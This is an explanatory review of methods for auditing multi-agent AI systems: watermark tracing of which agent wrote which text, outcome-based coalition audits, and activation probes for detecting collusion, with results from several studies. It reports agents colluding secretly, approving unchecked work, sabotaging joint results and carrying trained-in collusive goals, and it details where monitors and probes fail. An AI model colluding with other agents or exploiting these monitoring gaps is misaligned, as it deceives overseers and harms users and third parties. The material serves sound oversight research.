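A language model scores every possible next token before picking one, and the tracing software changes these scores slightly. It shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text, adds a faint pattern that also depends on the key, and then reverses the shuffle. As a result, the agent chooses some tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A single token provides almost no evidence of which agent wrote the text, but the evidence accumulates over a passage.

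The auditor needs only the text and the keys:

1. For each token and each agent *a*, look up the value *x*ⱼ(*a*) that the agent's pattern assigns to the token at position *j*.
2. Average these values over a sliding window of *w* tokens.
3. At each position, subtract the second-highest agent's average from the highest. This margin is large inside one agent's passage and small where the window covers two authors.
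4. Keep a running total of how far the margin lies above or below its mean. Where the total is furthest from zero, and beyond a set threshold, mark a change of author.
5. Assign each segment to the agent whose signal dominates it.

The score in step 2 is

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*)

where the sum runs over the *w* tokens that start at position *t*. Suppose a window inside C's passage scores 0.30 for C, 0.02 for P and −0.01 for T, so the margin is 0.28. A window that covers the end of C's passage and the start of P's might score 0.16 for C and 0.15 for P, a margin of only 0.01.

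Nian and colleagues tested the method on teams of four to six agents arranged in a star, a chain or a tree. It assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that saw only the text got 19% to 32% right, not much better than guessing. Two older marking schemes, with a separate key for each agent, reached 74% to 84%, so most of the improvement over reading the text alone comes from giving each agent a key.

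Accuracy was highest, at 86%, with a window of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. Two runs with 256 tokens gave 77% and 64%. With 16 tokens, accuracy fell to about 81%, so very short contributions are harder to attribute.

Altering the text after the agents write it also weakens the signal. Translating it into French and back lowered accuracy by about 2%, and into Chinese and back by about 5%. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered accuracy by about 6%. The researchers gave the method the true boundaries in these tests, so the figures exclude any extra errors from finding them. Heavier rewriting weakens the signal further, and nobody tested the method against an agent that tries to remove its mark or forge another's.

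Recovered names help but don't fully replace the originals. On the Who&When failure logs, a language model that read the whole log named the responsible agent in 54% of cases. The share fell to 4% without the agents' names and rose back to 24% with the names recovered from the marks.

The method can help only if the agents carried keys when the incident happened. If OpenAI had given each run its own key, investigators might have traced messages on the Hugging Face attackers' board without the transcripts. But the largest register in the tests held 14 keys, and that incident would have needed tens of thousands. With so many keys, some would match a short message well by chance. The method also couldn't distinguish between copies that shared a key.

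### The order of the text is not the map of contacts

Even a perfect result shows only which agent wrote which words and the order in which the passages appear. Nian and colleagues state that the resulting graph need not match how the agents communicated. The similarity of 0.91 to 0.95 they report between recovered and true transitions measures how closely the recovered order of the text matches the true order.

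In case 1 of the example log, P wrote the report alone. The method would attribute all of it to P and find no links, even if every figure came from R. If P had instead written an introduction, pasted in a passage by R and another by C, and added a conclusion, the transitions would be P→R, R→C and C→P. Two of these are real, so precision is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and recall is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The false link R→C appears again because adjacent passages in a document are no better evidence of contact than adjacent rows in a log.

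### Coordination without messages

Agents coordinate tacitly when each adapts to what the others do and they reach a result that suits them all without agreeing on it. Pricing is the standard example.

Suppose two pricing agents sell the same product to 100 customers a day. Each item costs €4, and an agent can charge €10 or €8. If both charge €10, they split the customers and each earns €300 a day. If one cuts its price to €8, it wins every customer and earns €400 that day. If the other matches the cut the next day, each earns €200 a day from then on. The first agent gains €100 on the first day, loses that gain on the second, and from the third day has earned less in total than if it had kept its price at €10. An algorithm can learn this from its own profits and keep its price at €10. The log would contain two columns of prices and no messages between the agents.

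*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which agents arrived at prices above the competitive level. The agents in Calvano and colleagues (2020) learned by trial and error. Those in Fish and colleagues (2024) were built on language models and had no explicit instructions to collude.

High prices alone are weak evidence of tacit coordination. Two agents may charge the same high price because they have the same instructions or because a shared supplier raised its price. A permutation test can't distinguish between these explanations if both agents charge €10 every day, since shuffling identical prices changes nothing. An investigator with a working copy of the market could force one agent to cut its price and observe the other. If the second agent never reacts, fear of retaliation probably doesn't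 explain the high price. If it matches the cut, retaliation becomes more plausible, though many sellers routinely match lower prices.

### Auditing by outcomes

When messages are missing or uninformative, an auditor can check whether a group of agents did better than the agents around it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for this. Its agents share a task, such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software tickets or scheduling meetings, and the task's joint score divides into a reward for each agent.

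Because the score is a known formula, the auditor can calculate what an agent would have earned from another action without rerunning anything. The agent's regret is

δᵢ = max *r*ᵢ(*x*′ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) − *r*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the agent's reward, *x*ᵢ is the action it took, *x*₋ᵢ is what the others did, and the maximum covers every action *x*′ᵢ open to it. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average inside. If two suspected agents each missed out on 1 point and three others on 4, 5 and 6, the advantage is 5 − 1 = 4.

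A positive advantage doesn't prove that the group took anything from the others, who may have chosen badly. The measure can also miss harm, because regret compares an agent's reward with the best one still available. Suppose two agents take the only easy tickets, and a duplicate claim earns nothing. A third agent that picks the best remaining ticket has no regret, however poor that ticket is. The auditor should also compare the agents' rewards directly.

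Nakamura and colleagues tested for unrequested collusion by giving two agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it. They compared these runs with runs in which all the agents used one public channel. In a second version, they told the pair to maximise their own combined reward. A language model also scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change from the runs with only a public channel | No instruction to collude | Told to favour the pair |
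|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the private channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 would rise about 32% of the time, and at least 15 would rise about 1% of the time. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel for planning.

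The agents' conversations often did not match the results. Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" to describe agents that plan in their messages to collude but then often choose ordinary actions.

| Do the messages suggest collusion? | Did the group gain an advantage? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Direct |
| Yes | No | Attempted, or "on paper" |
| No | Yes | Hidden |

An agreement on paper is evidence that agents communicated, but not that they produced anything together. The "hidden" type needs more caution, because luck or tacit coordination can produce the same result as a secret agreement.

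In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than groups of department agents, whose members had fewer useful actions. When the researchers told groups to sabotage the joint result even if it hurt their own results, groups with the resource agent did considerable damage. An audit that looked only for gains to the group could miss this sabotage, so it also has to measure the loss to the whole system.

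The framework assumes the auditor already knows which agents form the group, which is the biggest obstacle in practice. Among the 1,200 agents on the Hugging Face attackers' message board, many pairs would look successful by chance. The victim may also be outside the system. Rose and colleagues point out that the attack harmed Hugging Face but left no agents worse off. Comparing the agents' rewards would therefore not have revealed the harm.

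### Detection from a model's internal state

An operator with access to a model's internals can record its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and train a simple classifier on them, called a probe. Rose and colleagues used probes to look for collusion and built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test the probes.

The probes were trained on simulated committee discussions. In half the runs, two of the four members were told to push a particular option and given a private channel beforehand. The probe learns a direction *d* that separates the colluders' activations from those of honest members, and an agent with activations *z* gets the score *s* = *z* · *d*. The monitor combines the four scores. One method takes the highest, and another, suited to a pair of colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

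The researchers tested the probes, without retraining, on other kinds of tasks. One was a card game in which two players secretly shared information through ordinary-looking conversation. On this game, the best method for each of four models had an AUC (the probability that a collusive run scores higher than an honest one) of 0.99 or 1.00.

A language model that read the same conversations did worse unless it had examples of collusion in the same kind of game. Claude Sonnet 5 found all 20 collusive games with those examples, but only 11 with examples from the committee discussions. It raised no false alarms in either case, so the conversations did contain evidence of collusion.

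Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news reports. For Llama-3.1-70B, the model with the best results, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With only 36 honest runs, one false alarm would exceed that rate, at almost 3%, so the 38% is the share caught with no false alarms. In a test with Qwen3-32B, doubling the team to eight agents, with two colluders, lowered the methods' AUCs on these tasks to between 0.45 and 0.64.

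Agents in these tests colluded because the researchers told them to. Rose and colleagues therefore also used a setting developed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents check each other's work. A software fault prevents the agents from sending enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes approve the work anyway. The researchers labelled 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, and a language model found that agents stated collusive reasoning in only two of them. Three of the five detection methods performed at chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73.

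The figure of 2 in 229 doesn't establish that agents collude without saying so. The researchers leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. They counted a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded, although their definition of collusion requires two. They also searched for stated reasoning only in the agents' justifications of their verdicts and their later reflections, so they could have missed an agreement in the messages.

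### What the probes measure

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) argues that collusion probes mostly detect whether an agent received an instruction to collude, not whether it decided to. In NARCBench's committee discussions, only the colluders have a secret instruction, so a probe can succeed by recognising that instruction.

To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman reused NARCBench's committee scenarios and added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. They also let some agents choose whether to join, and trained a second kind of probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused.

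| Probe | AUC, colluders against refusers | After removing the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by the NARCBench recipe | 0.46 | not reported |
| Trained with refusers among the honest examples | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Trained on free choices | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The first probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers. The second seemed to separate them perfectly, but lost most of that ability when the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text and recomputed the activations. Without the instruction, the probe's input was unfamiliar, which could explain part of the drop. In three repetitions with another task or other models, the AUC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The instruction therefore seems to provide most, but not all, of the signal.

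The probe trained on free choices is better evidence that activations contain information about the decision, because every agent in its training data had the same prompt. The probe is still a weak alarm, since its best version caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A second objection is that a monitor that scores a discussion after the vote can detect collusion from the result. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, a rule that only checked whether agents voted for the colluders' option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote and detected nothing before it. They write that NARCBench scores its committee runs after the vote. The NARCBench paper is inconsistent about this. One passage describes taking activations from the three discussion rounds, while others refer to the final recommendation, so it is unclear how far the objection applies.

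To address the concern about prompts, Rose and colleagues varied the wording, gave all members the same final question, and trained a control probe on two random groups of honest agents, which it could not tell apart. But neither group had received an instruction to collude, so this control can't show whether the main probe was detecting such an instruction.

The critique also complicates the interpretation of the 2 in 229 figure. Mohsin and Rahman tested episodes that Shi and colleagues had released from the same kind of setting. Their probe performed at chance on these episodes, while a classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.89, because the agents colluded openly in their messages. These results don't directly contradict those of Rose and colleagues, which came from different runs, but they do suggest reading all the messages before concluding that a transcript contains no sign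 of collusion.

Colluders sometimes leave few public messages to analyze. In 57% of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committee task, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. Most of these attempts failed. A classifier given the option each member publicly supported in each round caught only 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Probes might help most when no prompt tells the agents to collude. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave every agent an honest prompt. One probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUC of 0.995, but at the threshold set on earlier data it also flagged 21% of the honestly trained runs. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected stylistic traces of the training examples.

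A high probe score also isn't evidence that an agent is linked to another. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, a probe always flagged a "colluder" that had no partners. Two agents can both score high because they received similar instructions, even if they never had contact.

To use probes, operators need to run them while the agents are working, or keep the model's weights and the full text of each agent's input so they can recompute the activations later. An investigator who has that text can look for a collusive instruction directly, so a probe that mainly detects the instruction would add little.
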